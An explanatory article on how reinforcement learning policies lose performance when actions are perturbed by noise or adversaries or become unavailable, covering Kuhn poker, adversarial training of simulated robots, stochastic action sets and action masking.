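# Robustness of learned policies to perturbed or restricted actions, and why an adapting opponent can make the loss catastrophic

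## Policies, games and what counts as graceful or catastrophic loss

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Many game-playing programs and robot controllers learn this way.

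Most of this training assumes that the agent's actions will remain available and have the same effects as in training. Often they don't, for example when motors wear out or companies shut down services that other people's programs rely on. Sometimes a small fault reduces the agent's reward only slightly. In other cases, especially in games against an opponent that keeps learning, losing one kind of move can reduce the agent's reward by nearly the maximum possible amount.

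### Agents, policies and actions

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For example, a delivery robot's policy might include turning left at a particular junction nine times in ten and right otherwise. The action set contains the actions available to the agent at a given decision, which at the junction might be left, right and stop. The reward might be +1 for each parcel delivered. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this aim for its collection of robustness tests.

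A policy need not come from learning. Someone who folds every hand of poker is following a policy too, just a bad one.

### A three-card poker game

Some of the clearest results on missing actions come from a tiny poker game. The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced it in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), and it is simple enough that he could solve it completely by hand. Researchers still use it as a test case, for instance in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025).

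Two players each put in an ante of 1 chip and draw one card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king. Nobody sees the third card. The first player either checks (declines to bet) or bets 1 chip. If the first player checks, the second player can check or bet 1 chip. If both check, the higher card wins the antes. A player who faces a bet must call it, by putting in 1 more chip, or fold and lose the ante. Nobody can raise, so a hand costs the loser 1 chip, or 2 if somebody calls a bet.

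Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. It is also a game of hidden information. A first player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the second player has the jack or the king, so they have to act the same way in both positions. The two positions form an information set, which is the set of all positions a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

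In games, a policy is usually called a strategy, and a mixed strategy leaves some choices to chance. Good poker requires a mixed strategy because a player who bets only with the king reveals the card, and the opponent folds. Kuhn showed that the second player has exactly one optimal strategy: always bet or call with the king, bluff with the jack one time in three after a check, and call with the queen one time in three after a bet. The first player has infinitely many optimal strategies. The simplest is to always check, then respond to a bet by calling with the king, folding the jack, and calling with the queen one time in three. If both play this way, the six equally likely deals have the following results.

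| First player | Second player | What happens | Average payoff to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | The king bets, the jack folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | The jack bluffs one time in three; the queen calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | The king bets; the queen calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | The jack bluffs one time in three; the king calls | +4/3 |
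| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

The payoffs over the six deals add up to −1/3, so the first player averages −1/18, or about −0.056 chips per hand. This is the value of the game to the first player, meaning the average payoff that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The value to the second player is +1/18. Kuhn attributed the first player's disadvantage to having to take the initiative.

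Giving up costs far more than that. A player who concedes every hand loses the ante each time, exactly 1 chip per hand, which is eighteen times the loss under good play. (The rules do not let the first player fold before there is a bet, so in practice giving up means checking and then folding to any bet. An opponent who always bets collects the whole ante every time.)

### Best responses and exploitability

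A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the other player. Kujur (2026) points out in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the best response to a first player who checks and folds is to bet with every card, including the jack. This works only because the first player never calls. Nobody should play this way against a competent opponent, who would call with the king and often with the queen.

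*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its best response. For a pair of strategies, exploitability is the average of the two gaps. In full Kuhn poker, whose value is −1/18, checking and folding earns −1 in the worst case, so its exploitability is 17/18.

Now suppose the first player can no longer bet or call, and so can only check and fold. This is a restricted game, meaning the same game with some of one player's actions removed. In this restricted game, checking and folding has zero exploitability because the first player has no better strategy, even though they still lose a chip every hand. An exploitability figure therefore means little unless we know which game it refers to.

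The measure can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a chess player can be, though the strong program is obviously better. Their remedy is to train an agent to beat the program and see how hard that is.

They also tested some deliberately bad players in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em. One that always folds loses 1.5 big blinds per game to its best response, summed over both seats. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) One that picks its actions at random loses 8.8. So a player who keeps putting chips in without good reason can lose several times as much as one who always folds.

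### Four ways for an action to go wrong

The mildest fault is noise, where the action carried out differs slightly from the one the agent chose. A typical cause is a worn actuator, the motor or valve that turns a command into movement. Gu and colleagues model noise by adding a small random number to the action. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) models something closer to steady wear by multiplying the commands by factors that stay the same throughout a trial, as if a motor delivered only 80% of the commanded force.

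In adversarial replacement, an attacker deliberately replaces the policy's chosen action with a worse one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give the example of attackers who manipulate a self-driving car's actuators while its driving policy remains sound.

Random unavailability is different, because the action is missing before the agent chooses. For example, snow closes a road on some days, and a route planner must choose from the remaining roads. Kujur's examples of permanent removal include a hardware failure that disables a robot's actuator, a new regulation that rules out a trading strategy, and a software company that withdraws an interface other programs were using.

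Noise and replacement are action perturbations, which change the chosen action before it takes effect without restricting the choice itself. Unavailability and permanent removal are forms of action removal, or masking, which takes an action out of the action set before the agent chooses. Kujur (2026) emphasizes this distinction in *When Actions Disappear*. The agent still has a decision to make under a bounded perturbation, however strong, whereas removal can leave it with only one option and therefore nothing to decide.

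Perturbing an agent's actions differs from restricting them, but an extreme perturbation amounts to a restriction. If an attacker turns every bet into a check, the agent can no longer bet, whatever it selects. Similarly, a motor limited to half its normal force in effect loses its strongest actions. How often the agent's chosen action is still carried out probably predicts the loss better than whether the change is called a perturbation or a restriction.

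### Opponents that stay put and opponents that learn

A robot working alone has no opponent, and gravity and friction do not change when one of its motors fails. In a game, an opponent may react when a player's actions are restricted. A fixed opponent keeps the strategy it had before the restriction, while an adapting opponent keeps learning and so moves towards a best response to whatever the restricted player can still do.

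When one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, in which the opponent's moves are one more source of chance. Timbers and colleagues rely on this equivalence. It no longer holds when the opponent adapts, because the opponent's moves then depend on the agent's weaknesses.

Many experiments get their adapting opponent from self-play, a form of training in which learning agents play both sides of a game. Often a single agent plays both sides, as in Kujur's experiments, where each agent stores separate estimates for the two seats. When Kujur removes actions from one seat, the agent keeps learning in the other and can come to exploit the restriction. *When Actions Disappear* also includes comparison trials in which Kujur freezes a copy of the agent before the removal and puts it in the opposing seat, so that only the restricted player keeps learning.

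The restriction need not come from the opponent. In Kujur's set-up, an attacker chooses which actions to remove, and the opponent plays the game that remains. An opponent can benefit just as much from an accidental breakdown.

### Restriction loss and adaptation loss

The total loss therefore has two parts. Restriction loss is the drop in payoff that the restriction causes against a fixed opponent, and adaptation loss is the further drop once the opponent has adapted to the restriction.

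Matching pennies separates restriction loss from adaptation loss completely. Each player shows heads or tails; one wins a point if the coins match, the other if they differ. The value of the game is zero, and either player can guarantee it by choosing at random. If the player who wants a match can only show tails, that player still wins half the rounds against an opponent who chooses at random, so the restriction loss is zero. An opponent who adapts will show heads every time and win every round, so the adaptation loss is one point per round. In Kuhn poker, a first player who can only check and fold has a restriction loss of 1/6 of a chip per hand against an opponent who sticks to the optimal strategy, and an adaptation loss of another 7/9 once that opponent learns to bet every time.

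The measured restriction loss can depend on whether the restricted player is allowed to relearn. If its own policy stays frozen, part of the loss may come from behavior that no longer suits the available actions and that a little more training would fix. Letting the player relearn, as Kujur does in the trials with a frozen opponent, gives a better estimate of what the missing action was worth.

### Graceful and catastrophic loss

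Engineers say a system degrades gracefully when each fault makes it a little worse instead of making it fail outright. The opposite in nuclear safety is a cliff edge effect, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines in its 2022 glossary as severely abnormal conditions caused by an abrupt change from one facility state to another after a small deviation.

"Graceful" and "catastrophic" also have other uses in AI research. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "gracefully" to mean that a language model should take a safe fallback, such as admitting that it does not know, when it would otherwise have to guess. That meaning concerns what the model does when it is likely to fail, not how its losses grow.

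Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, judge an outcome against two reference points. The first is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. They use this instead of the best possible performance, the usual benchmark in theoretical work, because an agent can fall well short of the best and still do good. Doing worse than the first point is harmful but not always catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To separate harm from catastrophe, they add a second, much lower point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first point towards the second.

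A game like Kuhn poker has two simpler reference points for testing whether a loss is graceful or catastrophic: the value of the game and the payoff from giving up.

- Loss is graceful if it stays in proportion to the severity of the change. Twice the severity should bring roughly twice the loss, or less.
- Loss is catastrophic if a small further change, or the opponent's learning alone, takes the agent to about what it would get by giving up, or worse.

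Severity can mean the size of an error or the probability that one occurs. For removal, it can mean the number of information sets at which an action is missing, each weighted by its reach, the probability that play arrives there. Removing an action from a position that never comes up causes no loss. Testing for the first kind of catastrophe involves increasing the severity in small steps and looking for a jump in the loss. Testing for the second involves holding the restriction constant, letting the opponent learn, and comparing the payoffs before and after. Matching pennies has no way to fold, but losing every round is equivalent to giving up, so removing heads is catastrophic on the second test even though the restriction loss was zero.

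A heavy loss can still be graceful if it is proportional to the fault, as when a robot covers half the distance because its motors deliver half their normal force.

The word "about" in the definition leaves room for judgment because learning agents occasionally try random actions, so their average payoff rarely lands exactly on −1. A result of −0.93 in Kuhn poker should still count. The choice of scale matters more. To compare different games, Kujur converts payoffs to a scale from 0 to 1, which in Kuhn poker runs from losing 2 chips to winning 2. Optimal play by the first player scores 0.49 on that scale and giving up every hand scores 0.25, so a player who gives up every hand appears to lose only about half of the optimal score. On a scale that runs from the payoff for giving up every hand to the value of the game, the same loss is 100%.

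## Actions that are changed before they take effect

A changed action does not always reduce performance much. If a walking robot pushes off slightly too hard with one leg, its controller can usually correct the error on the next step. The loss depends heavily on whether the changes are random or chosen by an adversary to do the most harm, and on how much opportunity the agent has to recover.

### Three models of interference

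Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full amount. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards.

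*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) adds an adversary to this model in two ways. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α at each step, choosing whichever action does the most harm in the long run. This is meant to represent events such as a sudden push to a robot.

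In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary partly changes the agent's action at every step. Actions are quantities, such as the torque on a joint, and the executed action is (1 − α)a + αa′, where a is the agent's action and a′ is the adversary's. If α is 0.1 and the agent commands 1 while the adversary commands −1, the motor delivers 0.8. Tessler and colleagues, who proposed the model, liken this to a constant opposing force, for example when a robot is heavier than its designers assumed.

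*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third version, the action-adversarial MDP (AA-MDP). The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the agent's action, and each component of δ must lie between −ε and ε. If a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.2, the adversary can shift each command by up to a tenth of the full range.

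The adversary in these models can learn without limit, but α or ε restricts how much it can do with what it learns, a restriction that a poker opponent doesn't face.

### When it pays to be unpredictable

In the PR-MDP, the agent never needs to randomize. The reason is easiest to see in an equation from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*. With α for the probability of interference, the value of a state s under optimal play is

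V(s) = (1 − α) × max Q(s, a) + α × min Q(s, b).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from carrying out action a in state s if both sides play optimally afterwards. The agent's choice, a, and the adversary's choice, b, appear in separate terms because only one of the two actions is carried out at each step. The agent therefore gains nothing by hiding its choice, and a deterministic policy that always chooses the action with the highest Q is optimal.

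In the NR-MDP the two actions mix, so the most harmful a′ may depend on a. Tessler and colleagues use a single-state example to prove that randomizing can help. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action, so the reward grows with distance from zero in either direction. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is (1 − 2α)², which is 0.64 when α is 0.1. If the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't tell which direction will lower the reward. Its best choice is 0, and the average reward is (1 − α)², or 0.81.

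The coin toss helps only because the adversary, who knows the agent's policy, doesn't know the result of the toss. It also helps in the AA-MDP, where a shift that hurts one action helps the other.

Tessler and colleagues nevertheless trained deterministic policies in both of their models, because the learning algorithm they built on produces only deterministic ones. Their training may therefore have been unable to reach the best policy in the NR-MDP. They also found training much harder to tune in that model, where slight changes in the settings sometimes changed performance radically.

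### What a small chance of interference can cost

Suppose a policy is learned without an adversary and then used in a PR-MDP. If each reward lies between 0 and R, we can derive an upper bound on the policy's loss in three steps.

1. The largest possible return is R + γR + γ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − γ).
2. A single interference can at worst destroy everything the agent would have earned from that step on. Measured from that step, this is at most R/(1 − γ).
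3. The adversary acts at each step with probability α, and harm at step t counts γᵗ times as much as harm now. The discounted number of interferences is therefore α + αγ + αγ² + …, or α/(1 − γ).

Multiplying the number of interferences by the most that each can cost gives a maximum loss of αR/(1 − γ)².

Halving α halves the bound, but the bound can be large even when α is small, because the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. If R is 1 and α is 0.01, the bound is 100, which is also the largest possible return. So at a 1% chance of interference per step, the bound no longer rules out losing the entire return.

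The bound overstates the damage because it counts the full loss from a second interference even if the first has already eliminated all future reward. Counting only the first interference gives a maximum loss of αR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))). This bound cannot be improved, because an agent that earns R at every step until the adversary first acts, and nothing from then on, loses exactly this amount. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of interference at each step (α = 0.01), the loss is about 50% of the largest possible return.

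A smooth bound therefore does not guarantee that performance will decline gradually, because the bound can still be very steep. The probability α is also a poor measure of severity unless it is multiplied by the number of steps over which the agent has something to lose, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps in this example.

### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a walker must take 100 steps along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal. The adversary takes over each step with probability α and always makes the walker step off the edge. The walker survives only if the adversary never takes over, which has probability (1 − α)¹⁰⁰.

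A more careful walker stays one row back from the edge, so only two interferences in a row are fatal. After a single interference, the walker is at the edge, and its next step takes it back to safety.

| Chance of interference per step | Expected interferences in 100 steps | Survival at the edge | Survival one row back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.6% | 79% |

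At the edge, the chance of dying rises smoothly with α, and doubling α never more than doubles that chance, so the loss is graceful by the test of proportion. Yet raising α from 0.001 to 0.05, which might look like a minor change in a motor's reliability, takes the walker from probable survival to almost certain death. One row back from the edge, the same increase leaves the walker with roughly a four in five chance of surviving.

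Liu and colleagues tested a version of this problem on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with a cliff along the bottom row between the start and the goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for falling, which also sends it back to the start. They trained one agent to expect interference with probability 0.2 and another to expect none. During testing, they replaced some of the agents' actions with either random moves or a step down towards the cliff. The agent trained to expect interference scored much higher overall.

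They also proved that, for problems with a limited number of states and actions, their algorithm for this preparation needs about as many trials as the best algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors.

Nie and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated maze, where a ball had to roll to a target. A standard learning algorithm found a path close to the walls, where a small error could cause a collision. With their training method, the ball kept a safe distance from the walls.

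### Training with an adversary

The standard remedy is to train the agent against the interference. Tessler and colleagues did this with robust policy iteration, which repeats two steps. The first holds the adversary's policy fixed and computes the agent's best policy against it. The second holds the agent's policy fixed and switches the adversary, in every state, to the action with the lowest estimated value for the agent. In the PR-MDP, each round multiplies the remaining error by γ or less, so the values converge to those of optimal play.

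Exact calculation works only for small problems. For simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues replaced both policies with neural networks, which removes the guarantee. They trained with α = 0.1, then tested on robots with changed masses and with random actions replacing some of the chosen ones. On most tasks, the agents did better than those trained without an adversary, even without these disturbances. One exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the PR-MDP version did worse than ordinary training. One explanation they offer is that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

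*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a similar problem in another line of research, where the adversary applies forces directly to the robot. The adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. Allowing the adversary to alter only the agent's actions limits its influence, but the paper describes this approach as less suitable for lasting changes in a robot's dynamics. That seems to conflict with the comparison between the NR-MDP and a heavier robot.

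Nie and colleagues avoid training a second agent altogether. Many learning algorithms estimate Q by repeatedly applying a Bellman operator, a rule that updates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the estimated value of what comes next. Their optimal-adversary-aware version assumes the worst perturbation at every later step:

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × average of [min Q(s′, a′ + δ)].

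Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. The minimum is over all perturbations δ of size ε or less, and the average is over the possible next states. Because the same rule applies at every step, the estimate accounts for an adversary that plans ahead. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's true value against its strongest adversary. In practice, a neural network estimates Q, and the search for the worst δ takes 15 to 20 small steps. The policy then learns from a weighted mix of this pessimistic estimate and an ordinary one.

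Nie and colleagues added the method to TD3, a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, and tested it on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. The table shows the average total reward per trial, with commands scaled from −1 to 1. For the strongest attack, they trained a separate worst-case estimate against each policy.

| Robot | ε | TD3, no attack | TD3, strongest attack | With the method, no attack | With the method, strongest attack |
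|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,548 | 719 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 0.2 | 3,953 | 740 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 3,155 | 621 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 9,745 | 2,941 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

The method raised every score, but its effect on robustness varied. Ant, a four-legged robot, kept 46% of its reward under attack, up from 13%. Walker2d, which has two legs, kept 25%, up from 19%. HalfCheetah's share fell from 30% to 27%, and it scored higher under attack only because it ran better without the attack. Its gain of 287 points under attack is also smaller than the margin of error.

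The results for ordinary TD3 also show that the harm depends heavily on how the perturbations are chosen. Random perturbations of up to 0.2 reduced Walker2d's reward by less than 1%, while the strongest attack of the same size reduced it by 81%, to 740 points. An attack based on ordinary Q estimates, which ignore future attacks, reduced it only to 1,938 points. Planning ahead therefore accounted for much of the strongest attack's harm.

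Nie and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack on Walker2d. The policy trained with their method lost 13% of its reward to the most damaging attack at ε = 0.1 and 75% at ε = 0.2, the strength it had trained for. Doubling the attack strength therefore made the loss more than five times as large. Ordinary TD3 lost 37% and 81%, so the training helped much more against the weaker attack. These results cover one robot at a handful of strengths, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the loss was not proportional to the attack strength.

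The older methods, which train in the PR-MDP and NR-MDP, did poorly in the same tests. Nie and colleagues report the better of the two results for each case. Without any attack, these were 705 on Ant and 1,461 on HalfCheetah, far below the scores of ordinary TD3. This seems to contradict the finding that training with an adversary improves normal performance. Part of the explanation may be that Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG and used DDPG as their baseline, and TD3 was designed to improve on DDPG.

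The newer method has a drawback too, since each training step takes longer. Training on Walker2d for the same number of steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9, mostly because of the search for the worst perturbation. However, the method needed fewer steps to match ordinary TD3 and did so in 2.7 hours.

### Random noise can also be too much

Random noise can be harmful. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a training method in which a recovery policy intervenes to keep a robot from falling. Its HalfCheetah tests added random noise to every action, and the robot trained under the same noise.

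| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The first increase in noise made no clear difference, given how much the results varied between runs. At 0.20, falls were ten times as frequent as without noise. Noise at that level was about as large as the recovery policy's own actions, so it could cancel the corrections meant to prevent a fall.

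In tests by Nie and colleagues, random perturbations of up to 0.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.12) reduced the reward of ordinary TD3 on HalfCheetah by only 8%. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the absolute size of the noise matters less than its size relative to the corrections the agent has to make.

### Robots that learn from recorded data

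The problem is worse for robots trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions out. Most such methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions because the agent cannot reliably judge others. But a robot with a weak motor needs stronger commands than usual to compensate. If the recordings come from healthy robots, those commands may be missing from the data, and the training method then discourages them.

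*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* tests a remedy. The researchers trained policies on recordings of expert behavior, then for a million steps in simulation, with faulty motors in some episodes. The faults changed each joint's torque by up to 30% for Hopper and HalfCheetah and up to 50% for Ant. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the most harmful combinations of torque changes. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

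| Robot | Offline only, no fault | Offline only, worst faults | After fine-tuning, no fault | After fine-tuning, worst faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 | 13.7 | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 12.1 | 89.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 | −21.0 | 130.0 | 91.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the worst faults made Ant perform worse than a robot moving at random. Afterwards, it came close to the expert score under those faults. The same amount of extra practice without faults raised its score only to 32.9, and practice with random faults raised it to 56.2, so most of the improvement came from practicing against harmful faults rather than from practicing longer. Training from scratch against the same kind of faults reached only 24.0, which suggests the robot benefits from learning to walk before it learns to cope with faults.

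Fine-tuning almost eliminated the faults' effect on Hopper's performance, but it also lowered normal performance by about a quarter. This loss was smaller when faults were made more frequent as the robot's score improved and rarer as it dropped. After three million steps with this method, Hopper scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 with the worst ones, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 under a schedule that only increased how often faults occurred.

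These gains are much larger than those Nie and colleagues report, but the faults are also easier to handle. The robot faces one consistent change in its body throughout an episode, whereas the attacks on Walker2d could change at every step. The researchers also computed the training faults in advance against the original policy, so they did not adapt as the robot improved. The tests did not include delayed commands or motors that reach their maximum force.

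### Keeping the task solvable

An adversary should be strong enough to teach the agent something without making the task impossible, and the right strength may vary from place to place. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong attack in open ground, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only way across, the attack has to be weaker there.

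The method therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. It compares the best return the agent can get without an attack to the best it can get under the strongest attack, then limits the attack so that the agent can still recover a chosen share of the difference. If the share is 1, the agent can still earn as much as it could without an attack, and if it is 0, the adversary can use its full strength.

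On a small grid with deadly squares, an agent trained against the strongest changes to its movements became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but it reached the goal when the share was set at 0.3.

Schott and colleagues then tried the method on HalfCheetah. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength coped well with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger ones. Training against random strengths protected them over a wider range. Training against the adjusted attacks worked better still, whether or not the agent was under attack, and the best share was 0.6. These robot tests altered the agent's observations, not its actions, so whether the method works as well for altered actions is still an open question. The bridge problem would remain in either case, because training can't help an agent that has no way to recover.

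## Actions that become unavailable when nothing adapts in response

Losing an action can leave an agent's performance unchanged or make it fail completely. Closing a bridge makes no difference to a driver who never uses it, but it puts a driver out of business if all their customers live across the river. In a task without an opponent, the effect depends mainly on what else the agent can do and whether it has learned to do it.

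### Action sets that vary at random

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) extends the MDP to actions that are not always available. In its stochastic action set MDP (SAS-MDP), a random draw at each visit to a state determines which actions are available, and the agent must choose one of them. The probabilities can depend on the state but not on anything that happened earlier, and at least one action is always available. One example in the paper is online advertising, where an ad becomes unavailable when the advertiser's budget runs low.

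The value of a state s under optimal play is

V(s) = average over A of [max Q(s, a) over the actions a in A],

with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′).

Here A is the set of available actions, r(s, a) is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is inside the average because the agent sees which actions are available before it chooses. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and is available 90% of the time, and the second best is worth 6 and is always available. The state is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

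Q(s, a) does not depend on which other actions were available, because taking a leads to the same reward and the same future whatever the alternatives were. The best policy is therefore to rank the actions in each state and take the highest-ranked one available. With 20 actions, one ranking per state gives the best choice for each of the more than one million possible sets of available actions.

The ranking must account for the chance that actions will be unavailable later, as Boutilier and colleagues show with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent earns 1/2 whether it stays or moves to the second. From the second, it can return by going up, which earns 1 but is available only with probability p, or by going down, which earns nothing. A policy computed as if every action were always available moves every time and earns an average of (1/2 + p)/2 per step. Staying in the first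 state earns 1/2 per step, which is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the policy that always moves earns 40% less than staying.

They also computed routes on a map of the San Francisco Bay Area, where one bridge was open with probability p and every other road with probability 0.5. When the policy took closures into account, the expected travel time rose gradually as p fell.

### A closed bridge

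Permanently removing actions leaves an ordinary MDP, but a policy learned before the removal may perform badly in it. Suppose a van earns 60 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per minute of driving, with a limit of 60 minutes. A bridge is 4 minutes from the depot, and the customer is 6 minutes beyond it. There may also be a detour that takes 16 minutes from the depot. Staying at the depot scores 0.

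The van learned its policy while the bridge was open, and the policy depends only on the van's location. When the bridge closes, the van drives up to it and has to turn back. At the depot, the policy sends it to the bridge again because the van's state doesn't record the closure. The van goes back and forth until time runs out.

| Situation | Old policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | 50 | 50 |
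| Bridge closed, detour available | −60 | 44 |
| Bridge closed, no detour | −60 | 0 |

The immediate loss is 110 points with or without a detour. After retraining, the loss is 6 points with a detour and 50 without one, where the van's best option is to give up.

Removing a fallback action does not reduce reward while the preferred action remains available, and having fewer actions to choose from can even speed up learning. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) points out that an agent with a restricted set of actions finds the best action sooner if the set still contains it, but keeps losing reward if it does not.

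Random closures can also increase the loss only gradually. If closures last all day and the driver remembers them, trying the bridge first takes 10 minutes when it is open and 24 when it is closed (4 there, 4 back and 16 by the detour). With closure probability c, the average is 10 + 14c minutes. Once c exceeds 3/7, taking the detour every day is quicker. The extra average time therefore rises in proportion to c until it reaches 6 minutes, then stays there.

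Retraining cannot lower the best achievable score, since the old policy is still available. The detour also does not get longer in response to the van using it.

*Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tested two faults on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, where scores closer to zero are better. The policies were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. Immediately after an elbow joint began to slip, the old policy scored −2.04, while an untrained policy scored −29.20. When a position sensor in the shoulder froze, both scored about −47.7, so the earlier training didn't help at first. After 50,000 more steps, keeping the old policy still helped with one fault but not the other.

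### Learning values when actions are missing

Q-learning estimates Q from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Boutilier and colleagues take the highest estimate only among the actions available at the time, and prove that the estimates converge if the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action.

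Large problems need function approximation, where states share weights and the guarantee no longer holds. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, give an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, each of which takes the agent to the state of the same name. There is no discounting, and all rewards are zero, so every correct value is zero.

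The approximation gives each action one weight. Going left has an estimated value of v in the left state and 2v in the right state, and going right has w and 2w. The weights start at v = −2 and w = −5. If the agent goes from the left state to the right state and the left action is missing there, the only estimate available is 2w, so the update moves w from −5 towards −10. Lowering w also lowers the target, 2w, so repeating the update sends w towards minus infinity.

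If the update doesn't exclude the missing left action, it uses that action's estimate, 2v = −4, because it is higher. The weight w then settles at the wrong value, −4.

The example is artificial because it repeats a single transition, but mild discounting would not prevent the problem, since the same update diverges for any γ above 1/2.

Chandak and colleagues instead use policy gradients, which change the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected return. They prove that their method converges under standard conditions, though possibly only to a local optimum. In tests where each action was available 80% of the time, Q-learning did about as well as their method on the San Francisco routes, where states shared no weights. In a simulated shop with 100 products to recommend, where states shared weights, Q-learning stopped improving early and ended with a worse policy.

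### How a mask enters a policy network

A policy network usually produces a number called a logit for each action. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. To remove the first action, a mask replaces its logit with a very large negative number, which makes its probability effectively zero. The probabilities of the other two actions rise to 73% and 27%.

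Masking an action divides its probability among the remaining actions in proportion to their previous probabilities. The agent's behavior right after the removal therefore depends on preferences among those actions that may hardly have mattered during training.

Most masks block actions that would fail anyway, such as going downstairs where there are no stairs. A mask can also remove useful actions, including ones an attacker selects. A masked action's logit receives no gradient, as *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) shows for a factory scheduler that must handle machine failures. The network therefore learns nothing about the action from states where the mask blocks it.

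The main alternative to masking is to leave invalid actions in and penalize them. *VAM* (2026), which studies language models that play chess, notes that an unlimited penalty gives the same optimal policy as a mask. Learning with penalties can still be much harder. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) found that masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), which studies masks that the agent has to discover for itself, attributes such failures to treating the fixed fact of whether an action is allowed as if it were a noisy reward.

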